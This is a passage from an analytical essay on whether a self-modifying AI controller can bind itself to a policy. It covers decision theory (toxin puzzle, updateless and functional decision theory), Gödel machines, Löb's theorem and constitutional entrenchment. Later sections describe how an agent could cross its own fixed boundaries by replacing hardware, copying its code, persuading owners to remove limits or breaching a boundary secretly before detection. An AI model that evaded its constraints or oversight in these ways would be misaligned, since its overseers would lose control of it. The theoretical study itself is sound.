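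The other is a *Sollbruchstelle*, a German engineering term for the part of a machine designed to break first, so that the damage stays small and easy to repair. The gold standard had no such part, and its collapse was extremely costly to the countries that had relied on it. Germany reorganized its central bank in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting its economy. The lock on a controller could also have a planned weak point. In an emergency that no rule covered, it might let the controller pause a subsystem but not rewrite it, so that the subsystem would still be intact if the emergency turned out to be a false alarm.

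## Can a policy fixed in advance take the place of a lock?

Every lock so far has needed something that the controller can't change, such as a sealed chip, an outside checker or a fee. A controller would need none of these if it could decide, before the part began its search, to accept every project, and then stick to that decision. But when a bad project arrives, the controller's only reason to accept it will be that it earlier decided to. Philosophers have argued for forty years about whether that is reason enough.

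### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, the billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The terms forbid tricks such as making a side bet or hiring a hypnotist.

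A million dollars is worth a day of illness, so you would like to intend to drink the toxin. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, and it seems impossible to intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do.

The controller is in much the same position. The part's hard work is like the million dollars, and accepting a bad project is like drinking the toxin. By the time the controller has to accept the project, the part has already done the work.

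Philosophers disagree about what the obstacle is. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* proposes that you can't intend an action if you believe you will have no motive that could explain doing it when the time comes. But *Toxic intentions* (2024) reports three experiments suggesting that the ordinary concept of intention has no such restriction, and that people regard intentions as just as voluntary as decisions. For a controller that can edit its own plans, forming the intention is easy, because it can write "accept every project" into its program tonight. But the subsystem needs to know whether that instruction will still be there tomorrow, and whether the controller will act on it.

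### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational person can be resolute. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at steps where she would otherwise prefer to do something else. Strotz's saver, by contrast, can only plan around his future disobedience or restrict his future choices in advance.

David Gauthier defended a more limited view. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes him as saying that it can be rational to keep a commitment even when some alternative would now be better, provided that you expect your life to go better than if you had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because being rich and ill for a day is better than never getting the money. Macintosh (2022) lists among Gauthier's principles that it is never rational to act on an intention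 if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it.

The boss's commitment can fail this condition in the numerical example. If she commits to accepting everything and the first project is bad, accepting it will lower her payoff by 0.5. Without the commitment, she could have rejected any bad project and lost nothing. Keeping her word therefore leaves her worse off than never having given it, so under Gauthier's test she is no longer bound by it. The subordinate can work this out in advance, so he searches no harder than before. Under the same test, she might still be bound by a single commitment covering a hundred searches if she received enough in return for making it, because she could then expect to come out ahead overall despite the bad projects.

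Michael Bratman thought that resolute choice asks too much. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, he looked for a position between two extremes. Resolution leaves people unable to respond when their ranking of the options changes, while the opposing view, sophistication, can't explain why someone should ever resist a temptation that she currently ranks first. Bratman proposed a no-regret condition, which says roughly that you should stick to a plan if you expect to be glad, once it is over, that you did. A dieter who refuses a second dessert will be glad the next morning, but someone who drinks the toxin after the money has arrived will not, and neither will a boss who accepts a project that leaves her 0.5 worse off.

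The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" because they would obey a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Bratman also thought McClennen's view seemed open to the same charge, at least as an account of how people should reason. But he conjectured that the view might better suit the design of artificial planners with limited resources. The designer of such a planner chooses its whole architecture at once and can judge it by its overall results.

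### Is being unable to bind oneself a flaw?

If a resolute policy is irrational, perhaps a rational agent needs some other way to bind itself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses a puzzle called Satan's Apple to show how badly an agent can do if it cannot bind itself.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within minutes. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden. In Meacham's version (*Binding and Its Consequences*, 2009), the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

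Suppose Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no effect on her later choices. Whatever she does later, taking the current piece gives her a little more apple and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many pieces, so she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she ends up with the whole apple, worth 1, and is expelled, which is worth −10. She would have been 9 units better off if she had refused every piece. Eve's values never change, and she makes no mistake at any step. A plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help if she can revise it, because she will have the same reason to take the next piece.

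Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and suffers because she cannot bind herself. They add that a rational agent should welcome the ability to bind itself if it can acquire it, for example by becoming someone who follows a plan without reflection. Eve's binding would have to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many. A controller's lock can be less reliable and still preserve part of the gain.

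Meacham thinks this excuses standard decision theory too easily. If a theory leads an agent to disaster, showing that she would have avoided it with an extra ability doesn't defend the theory, because that describes a different situation. She might also have avoided disaster if she were omniscient. The defence would work if every rule led agents without the extra ability to disaster, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't. His rule requires the agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judged by her initial beliefs and values, whether or not she ever bound herself or even thought about it. He called this committal decision theory in the 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory in the published paper.

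In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, but he stresses that someone who has truly bound herself no longer decides anything when the time comes. She has turned her future self into an automaton that executes the plan. A self-modifying agent therefore faces the problem of the removable lock again, since an automaton that can rewrite itself is not fully bound. Meacham's rule avoids the problem because the agent keeps deciding, and the rule changes only the standard by which the agent decides.

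### Updateless decision theory

The programmer Wei Dai worked out a similar rule for artificial agents in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009, before anyone used the name "updateless".

Dai imagines being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensor data. It has to produce an output, Y.

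1. It starts with a list of programs, each describing a way the world might be, and with preferences about how those programs should run.
2. It looks for every place where one of these programs runs S on the input X, or runs anything that is logically bound to give the same answer.
3. For each possible output, it estimates how the programs would run if S gave that output in all those places.
4. It chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

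Dai's algorithm keeps every possible world that conflicts with what it has observed, whereas an ordinary agent would begin by discarding them. If the algorithm's answer to X affects what happens in a world where X was never observed, that effect still counts.

Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. An AI that sees heads and updates on it will keep its money, because the $10,000 is no longer available. Dai's algorithm instead compares the two possible answers across both worlds. Paying leaves the AI with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So the AI pays, even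 though it can see that the coin landed heads.

The algorithm can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, it has to give the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. Its best strategy is to base each answer on the balls that remain, as a statistician would. Observations guide what the algorithm does, but they don't change which worlds its preferences cover.

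Dai later corrected a flaw in the first version. Suppose the AI sees a coin toss and may choose $10 or $20, but gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. If it expects to say $10 in the other case, $10 is its best answer here too, so it can get stuck. The corrected algorithm, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, chooses all its answers together. For every rule *f* that assigns an output to each possible input, it computes

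EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(*f*, E) is the algorithm's estimate of how likely that history is if it follows *f*. It picks the rule with the highest score before it looks at any input. When the input arrives, it looks up what the rule prescribes.

### The policy in numbers

In the original example, the controller can receive two inputs, a good project or a bad one, and can accept or reject each. This gives four policies, and the part adjusts its search to the one it expects.

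| Policy | Search | Controller's payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Accept only good projects | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Accept only bad projects | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting everything clearly yields the largest joint surplus. A controller that cares only about its own payoff is indifferent between the top two policies, so it needs a share of the gain to prefer this one. Suppose the part gives up 0.1 in advance, perhaps as processing time, to any controller that adopts the policy of accepting everything. The controller's payoff rises to 0.225, and the part keeps 0.15, more than the 0.0625 it would get if the controller accepted only good projects. An updateless controller therefore adopts the policy. When a bad project arrives, it looks up the prescribed answer, accepts the project and loses 0.5.

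An updateless controller, which fixes its policy in advance, does this without a lock, and so avoids the regress of locks on locks. If a controller claims to accept every project but plans to rewrite itself as soon as a bad one arrives, its policy is in effect to accept only good projects, and an updateless controller scores it as such. Rewriting itself is one more output that the policy can choose or avoid.

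A controller that cares about the joint surplus doesn't need the advance payment. In the variant where a bad project lowers the controller's payoff by 1.2, accepting every project yields a joint surplus of 0.2, while accepting only good ones yields 0.1875. An updateless controller with benevolent goals therefore accepts a project that it knows will lower the joint surplus by 0.2. Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only worlds that don't react to the agent's policy.

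A policy can also be selective. In the example with rare disasters, an updateless controller that cares about the joint surplus would accept ordinary losing projects and reject disasters. That gives a surplus of about 0.371, which a lock could match only with a free and accurate checker.

#### What the part has to know

None of this works unless the part's search responds to the controller's actual policy, so the part must be able to predict that policy or read it from the code. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect, but how accurate it must be depends on what is at stake. For the benevolent controller, the advantage was small, 0.2 over 0.1875. Suppose the part initially thinks either policy is equally likely, then examines the controller's code and reads the policy correctly 90% of the time. The part hedges, so accepting everything now yields 0.199 on average, while accepting only good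 projects yields 0.204. Accepting everything is better only if the part is right at least about 93% of the time. The self-interested controller with the advance payment has more room for error. At 90% accuracy, it still expects about 0.20 from accepting everything and 0.16 from accepting only good projects, if the part pays whenever it reads the code as accepting everything.

#### What the controller has to do

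The controller also has to follow the policy it has chosen. Meacham describes a person with a drinking problem who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go. The rule ranks strategies by how good they would be if she followed them, without accounting for the chance that she won't.

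A controller that reasons in this way for most purposes but gives in to large temptations has the same weakness. It will choose to accept everything, but it will not follow through when a project requires a large enough sacrifice. A part that can examine the controller's code would have to check all of it for such exceptions, because it would learn little from reading only the section that states the policy.

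### Agents that start out differently

An agent built to be updateless has its policies from the beginning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a self-modifying agent built some other way would adopt these policies only in part, even after it saw their advantages.

Causal decision theory, which most decision theorists treat as the standard, evaluates each action only by what it would cause. Suppose an agent that follows this theory is about to be copied and will then play a game against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can see that the copy will inherit any change it makes to itself, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it considers the same rewrite only after the copying, it reasons that nothing it does can now affect the copy, so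 it leaves itself unchanged and both defect.

The agent wants the same thing at both times, but the events it can still cause have changed. More generally, at any moment such an agent would rewrite itself to follow the policies that look best from then on. It could then make commitments that affect predictions others have yet to make, but not predictions based on what it used to be.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with retro-blackmail. A researcher has obtained an agent's original source code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides.

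The agent ought to rewrite itself so that it never pays. The researcher would foresee this from the original code and leave the agent alone. But a causal agent reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, which its own choice can't affect. If that copy is the kind that would pay, the virus is coming anyway, and paying $100 million will be better than losing $150 million. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being able to refuse.

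A similar problem could arise between a controller and its parts. Suppose an old part learned to predict the controller by training against a saved copy of the controller's original code, while a new part will read the code as it stands tomorrow. A causal controller has a reason to commit to restraint towards the new part, but not towards the old one, whose expectations are already fixed. The old part therefore keeps searching at 0.25, and the controller keeps rejecting its bad projects. This is easier to solve than retro-blackmail, because the old part could be given the new code to read, and the controller would then have a reason to change. But the commitment won't cover any part whose expectations can't be updated.

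Choosing policies instead of actions closes this gap only if the agent also treats its decision as settling what every copy of its algorithm does, including copies made in the past. Dai's algorithm does this in its second step. However, Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This hardly matters for the four policies in the table, because one can work out how the part would respond to each, but it is a serious problem for a large program that has to reason about its own output.

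### Is it irrational to accept a known loss?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a closely related proposal, functional decision theory, in 2017. An agent that follows it considers everything that would happen if the theory recommended each possible action, including the effect on anyone who has predicted the recommendation. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

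Schwarz considers a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane because the victim is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

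The philosopher William MacAskill devised an even harsher case, which a LessWrong essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, retells in a modified form. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one will cover your living room in glitter. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box. It would have kept the left box empty if it had expected you to take that one. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Before it makes its prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a negligible risk of death and will almost certainly save you hours of cleaning. Under functional decision theory, you should therefore take the left box, even though you can see the bomb inside.

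Much of the disagreement is about what it means for an agent to do well. Schwarz grants that if an engineer wanted to build an agent that would do best over its whole lifetime, the effect of its dispositions on other agents would matter. A controller choosing its own policy is in the engineer's position. The part's behavior depends on its prediction of whether the controller will accept the bad project, not on whether philosophers would call the controller rational.

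The philosophical dispute could still affect the outcome if the controller can think about decision theory. A controller that reads Schwarz's argument between the search and the decision, and finds it convincing, may reject the project after all, and a part that expects this will search less.

#### Environments that punish the policy

Schwarz also denies that policies of this kind always win. His example builds on Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1,000 and another holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second, and a predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected you to take that box alone. People disposed to take one box get $1 million, while people disposed to take both get $1,000. In a variation that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the second box only for people who would have taken *both* boxes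 in the original problem. Everyone now takes both, but those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

An updateless agent can reply that it scores its policy across all the problems it expects to face. If it thought the two problems were equally likely and the predictions perfect, it would compare totals of $1,001,000 and $1,002,000 and choose to take both boxes in each. A reader of Schwarz's post replied instead that people constantly reward trustworthiness, but demons who punish it are rare. On both replies, the best policy depends on the environment. A controller might well have a part that punishes restraint. In the numerical example the part can't influence whether a project is good, but a part with that influence might stop checking quality once it knew the controller would accept anything.

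#### Changing values instead

Schwarz would prefer to get the same behaviour by changing what the agent cares about. A person with a vengeful streak refuses to pay a blackmailer because paying would hurt his pride more than exposure would hurt him, and he needs no new decision theory to refuse. Similarly, a controller that gave the part's payoff more than half the weight of its own would accept every project that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises the part's by 1.

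This applies the remedy of rewriting a part's motives to the controller instead, and it is probably the simpler solution for the original example. It doesn't fit the variant in which a bad project lowers the controller's payoff by 1.2. To accept such a project, a controller that already cares equally about both payoffs would have to value the part's payoff more than 1.2 times as much as its own. That weighting would make it misjudge other decisions in which the two payoffs conflict.

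#### A theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes keeping the policies but dropping the claim that they are rational at every moment. Everyone in the debate agrees that it would be beneficial to bind oneself before a prediction is made. The essay therefore suggests making a single "great commitment", as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational, while commitment theory would be the study of which situations the great commitment covers. Suppose a driver gives a stranded traveller a lift out of the desert because the driver predicts that she will pay $1,000 in the city. She then pays because she is committed, though she might agree that paying gains her nothing by that point.

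The essay's author doesn't think the framing ultimately succeeds, because explaining why it is correct to keep the commitment raises the metaphysical questions the framing was meant to avoid. Dai objected in the comments that the essay gives up too easily on a conception of rationality under which an agent could simply always do what is rational.

A self-modifying agent that reasons updatelessly has no wish to escape its policy, so it needs no lock. If it instead makes a great commitment but still sees each bad project as a loss to avoid, it will have a reason to rewrite itself whenever one arrives. The essay compares the great commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early. Such resolutions often work for people, but people can't edit their own minds in the morning, as a self-modifying agent could.

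### Choosing what to learn from

An updateless agent judges policies by beliefs it held at an earlier time, which could be when it was first switched on or an hour ago. Choosing an earlier time can support more commitments, but the agent knew less then.

The controller needs to use some of what it has learned since it was built, such as the discovery that one project in a hundred is a disaster. But it should not act on learning that a particular project is an ordinary loser. These two kinds of information seem easy to separate in the example, where the controller learns general facts before the search and particular facts after it. In practice, it often learns both from a single project. A bad project of an unfamiliar type is evidence about all the projects to come, and also a reason to reject that project.

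The agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can predict that unwelcome facts will sway it. Otherwise, the agent has in effect fixed its policy without those facts. So updatelessness turns the problem of whether to keep a commitment into one of which information should be able to change it. Even mathematical facts raise this problem. An agent that might face a counterfactual mugging based on the trillionth digit of pi has a reason not to compute that digit, although it might need it for something else.

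The problem gets worse when the part can also commit itself. Suppose the part resolves not to search at all unless the controller hands over 0.1 of the 0.125 it would otherwise get. A controller that learns of this will agree, since 0.025 is better than nothing. If the controller had already resolved never to give in to such demands, it would probably not have received one. Each side therefore does better by committing first, before it learns what the other has done or even thinks carefully about it. If both do so, the part never searches and both get nothing.

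### Possibilities nobody thought of

A policy can prescribe sensible answers only for inputs that the agent considered when it chose the policy. Suppose the controller has considered good projects and bad ones that reduce its payoff by 0.5, but has never imagined one that would reduce it by 10. When such a project arrives, the controller may classify it as bad and accept it, as its policy requires, destroying 9 units of joint value.

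In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a remedy called open-minded updatelessness. When the agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it goes back to its earlier standpoint, adds the new possibility, and asks which policy it would have chosen. It still ignores news of a kind it had already allowed for. Once the controller adds disasters, it finds that its earlier self would have chosen to reject them, so it rejects this one. It still accepts an ordinary losing project, because its earlier self had already considered that kind and decided to accept it.

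The part can rely on this only if the controller doesn't find new possibilities whenever it is convenient. Almost any project is new in some respect, and a controller that stands to lose 0.5 has an incentive to treat it as new. If the controller rejected one in five ordinary losing projects as something it had never thought of, a part that knew this would search at about 0.45 in the original example, compared with 0.5 under a strict policy. Researchers still disagree about whether open-mindedness improves the trade-off between learning and commitment or only helps an agent choose a reasonable point on it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* takes the view that the proposal probably doesn't work.

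## Can part of the architecture be put beyond the agent's reach?

An updateless controller keeps its policy only while it reasons in the same way, and a controller that can rewrite itself could start reasoning differently. The managers in Dayan and Hinton's maze could not change the code that contained their rule. That code was a fixed boundary, a portion of the architecture that the agent's own operations cannot change. If the rule "accept every project" were part of a fixed boundary, the part could search at 0.5 without predicting how the controller would reason when a bad project arrived.

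### What people cannot edit

Humans have many parts that they cannot change at will. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line that ends in arrow tails looks longer than an equally long line that ends in arrowheads, even to someone who has just measured both. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained such cases by proposing that perception depends on modules, specialized systems that use a limited store of information and have no access to the rest of what a person believes. Zenon Pylyshyn called such systems cognitively impenetrable. He argued in 1999 that an early stage of vision is impenetrable, although people still choose where to look and how to interpret what they see.

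Fodor thought this rigidity was useful, because an animal that saw only what it expected or hoped to see would overlook predators. A controller has a similar reason to use an error checker that it can't adjust to make its plans pass.

But a module's output is protected only from being revised, and the rest of the system can still ignore it. Someone who has measured the lines in an optical illusion can ignore how they look, and the visual system will keep working just as hard. A part that searches for projects, however, does less work when the controller ignores what it finds, so it needs protection from rejection as well as from revision.

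Even perception is not completely fixed. Paul Churchland objected to Fodor in 1988 that people who wear inverting lenses gradually adapt to them. So although people can't change how they see just by deciding to, they can change it indirectly by wearing the lenses.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that anger can make a threat credible and affection can make a promise credible. Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief may steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could recover it in court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. A thief who expects Jones to weigh these costs can steal the briefcase safely. Jones therefore benefits from having a temper, because a thief who expects him to be too angry to weigh the costs will leave the briefcase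 alone.

Guilt could do the same for the boss in the numerical example. If breaking her word would feel as bad to her as losing 0.6, she would accept a bad project and lose 0.5. A subordinate who knew this would search at 0.5. But if only half of all bosses felt such guilt and he couldn't tell which, he would search at 0.375, as he would under a lock that failed half the time.

Emotions therefore need visible signs. Frank thought that facial expressions and tone of voice could serve as these signs because people find them hard to control. He, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this by letting strangers talk for half an hour before playing a game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Participants also predicted their partners' choices, and the people they expected to take advantage did so about twice as often as participants in general, so the signs were informative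 but far from reliable.

Frank's account depends on people being unable to switch their emotions off. A boss who could delete her guilt after the search would reject the bad project and feel fine, so her subordinate would have no reason to rely on the guilt, even if it was genuine while he was searching.

This problem disappears if she minds breaking her word, and not just feeling guilty. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents judge any change to themselves by the goals they have before making it. A boss who reasoned like them would see that deleting this concern would lead her to break a promise, so she would keep the concern. An editable value can therefore last if it is one of the agent's own goals. But an agent has every reason to remove an editable feeling that it only wants to avoid. A subordinate who sees that she looks guilty can't tell whether he is relying on a goal of hers or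 on a feeling she would rather remove.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a design for an agent with almost no fixed parts. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The machine may rewrite any of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its goals and whatever it knows about its surroundings.
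2. The proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. It divides its time according to how promising each one seems at the start.
3. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that, at some time *t*, u(switch at *t*) > u(do not switch at *t*), where u is the expected value of the future by the machine's current goals.
4. When it finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

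The search proceeds in phases. In phase *i*, the machine runs every proof-generating program whose initial probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for a number of steps equal to 2ⁱ times that probability. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps looking for better rewrites, so a proof that switching is better also proves that the machine should not wait. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, as long as its axioms are consistent.

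The machine's goals are well protected. It can change its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better by the standards of the old one, so it can't give itself a function just because it yields large rewards. Its other parts have much weaker protection, since the machine will remove any part once it proves that it would do better without that part. When a bad project arrives, the machine can easily prove that rejecting it saves 0.5. If a rule forbids rejection, the machine can prove almost as easily that deleting the rule is worthwhile.

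However, a Gödel machine could also bind itself before the search. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Suppose a part again offers the controller 0.1 in advance for accepting every project. The controller could then prove that it should replace itself with a simple program that accepts everything and never looks for another rewrite. The part must be able to inspect this program before searching. The controller would also give up any later improvements, so the proof would have to show that 0.1 per search is worth more than all of them.

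### The level underneath

Even a Gödel machine can't rewrite all of itself in software. Schmidhuber excludes the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, from what the machine can rewrite. Its programs also can't change what its processor does with each instruction.

Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that every system that changes itself rests on an "inviolate level" that it cannot change. In M. C. Escher's *Drawing Hands*, two hands appear to draw each other, but Escher drew both, and neither can draw him. Hofstadter also imagined a version of chess in which a move can change the rules, the rules for changing the rules, and so on. The players would still depend on some conventions that no move could alter, such as taking turns. Similarly, a program can rewrite itself only because the hardware running it keeps following its own fixed rules.

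Hofstadter's claim is plausible, but an inviolate level helps protect a part of the agent only if that level contains or somehow enforces the rule protecting the part. A processor that reliably executes an instruction to accept a project will also reliably execute one to reject it. Similarly, the laws of physics are more fixed than any program, but they don't prevent people from breaking promises.

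### The Löbian difficulty

A machine that acts on its own proofs runs into a problem when it tries to rewrite the code that produces or uses them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew attention to this problem, named after the logician Martin Löb, in 2013. Weaver (2013) sets out several versions in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. The central argument has five steps.

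1. A machine reasons in a formal system S, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. It may act only after it has proved in S that the action is acceptable.
2. It considers replacing itself with a new version that follows the same rule and also reasons in S.
3. Before it approves the new version, it has to be sure that whatever the new version proves will be true. It therefore needs the principle "if S proves A, then A" for every statement A on which the new version might act.
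4. According to Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if S proves A, then A" only when it can already prove A.
5. The machine therefore can't establish the principle in general, so it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The result is easiest to see when A is a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. To prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", the machine would have to prove that S is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The machine can still check any single proof line by line, but it can't approve in advance all the proofs its successor will find. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but if every generation did this, the machine would keep losing reasoning power.

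Schmidhuber answers the worry that later rewrites might be destructive by pointing out that a Gödel machine must take all of them into account before making the first. Löb's theorem suggests that the machine will often be unable to find the proof this requires. That difficulty might keep it from replacing its proof searcher, but not from overriding S on a single project, because it can reject a bad project with a short calculation and no general principle about S.

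Weaver proposes adding a symbol to the system that means "assertible", or having a perfect justification. The extended system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the system can't generally infer A from "A is assertible". Weaver then gives the machine the rule that if A would permit an action, so does "A is assertible". The machine can then act when an assistant reports having proved A, even if the proof is too long to check.

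This works well for an assistant that only proves theorems. An assistant that also acts is much harder to justify, because the machine has to justify all of the assistant's future decisions. One of Weaver's suggestions is therefore to let the assistant think but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. For example, it might be allowed to improve the code that finds proofs, but not the code that determines what a proof permits it to do.

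A controller could thus have its own reason to want a fixed boundary, which is to be able to trust the results of its rewritten code. The fixed code would also be a suitable place for the protected part, because it would include the step at which the controller accepts or rejects a project. But Weaver's proposal is about how to justify a rewrite, and it doesn't explain what would stop a machine that wanted to cross the boundary.

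### Boundaries made of matter

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a real agent with the player of a video game. The player is outside the game, so nothing that happens on the screen can alter the workings of his brain. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and it can affect its own memory and processor as it affects other physical objects.

A boundary inside the agent restricts only its internal operations. If its software can't change a chip, the agent can hire an engineer to replace the chip. It can also copy its code to a computer without that restriction, or persuade its owners to remove the boundary. Similarly, a person can affect their visual system indirectly by wearing inverting lenses. Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not extend its own hardware. If it had a hundred years to live, it might spend the first ten building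 faster computers. It could then decide which parts of the new hardware, if any, its programs could not change.

On this view, which also applies to trusted hardware and outside key-holders, a boundary makes overriding difficult but never impossible. The numerical example shows roughly how difficult it has to be. While the rule "accept every project" holds, the part searches at 0.5 and the controller earns an average of 0.125 per search. If the controller secretly broke through the boundary, it could reject bad projects while the part still searched at 0.5, and it would earn 0.25. Once the part noticed, it would search at 0.25, and the controller would earn 0.125 again.

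The controller therefore gains 0.125 for each search that the part makes before detecting the breach. If detection takes forty searches, the controller gains 5, so the boundary deters a breach only if the controller loses more than 5 by crossing it. If detection takes four searches, a loss just above 0.5 is enough. A weak boundary can therefore protect the part as well as a strong one if it lets the part detect breaches sooner.

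The objection is less serious for an agent with few ways to affect the world. If crossing a boundary would require more resources than the agent could ever have, the boundary is effectively impossible to cross. But a self-modifying agent may be able to do much more after a few years of improvements, and crossing would then become easier unless someone kept strengthening the boundary.

### Can a legislature bind itself?

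Constitutional lawyers have long debated a similar question about sovereign legislatures. A legislature entrenches a law by making it harder to repeal than other laws. Suppose a parliament that can pass any law by a simple majority declares that only a two-thirds majority may repeal a certain right. A simple majority might still be able to repeal the right, either directly or by first repealing the two-thirds rule.

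H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), traced the disagreement to two ideas of unlimited power, which he illustrated with an omnipotent God. A God with continuing omnipotence could do anything at every moment, and so could never limit what he could do later. A God with self-embracing omnipotence could use his power once to give some of it up permanently. British courts treated Parliament's power as continuing, so no parliament could bind the next. Hart thought that logic did not require this, and that which kind of power a legislature had depended on the rule its courts accepted.

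A controller that can undo any change to itself has continuing omnipotence, like Hobbes's sovereign, so it cannot bind itself. A Gödel machine that deletes its proof searcher uses a self-embracing power, which is the power to limit itself irrevocably. Which kind of power an agent has depends on how its designers built it.

#### Amendment clauses that amend themselves

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a constitution's amendment clause could be used to change that same clause. Suppose the clause requires a two-thirds majority, and two-thirds of the legislature vote to raise the requirement to three-quarters. The new clause gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), Ross argued that a valid argument can't have a conclusion that contradicts its premises. He inferred that there must be a deeper rule,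 which requires officials to obey the authority named in the clause until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor. The amendment procedure can't change this rule, so it resembles Hofstadter's inviolate level.

Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that the two clauses don't conflict, because the old one applies before the change and the new one after it. Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), accepted that self-amendment is a contradiction in formal logic, but observed that legal systems permit it. He concluded that a clause is valid because people accept it as law, whether or not anyone can derive it from an earlier clause.

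Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which every move is a proposal to change the rules. Some of the initial rules are "immutable", which only means that the players must vote unanimously to make them mutable before changing them in the ordinary way.

Hart's reply works well for software because a program can overwrite its own update procedure at a definite moment without contradiction. Suber's conclusion also has a counterpart in software, where a rule depends on the code that acts on it, much as a constitutional clause depends on the courts that apply it.

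#### The upper house of New South Wales

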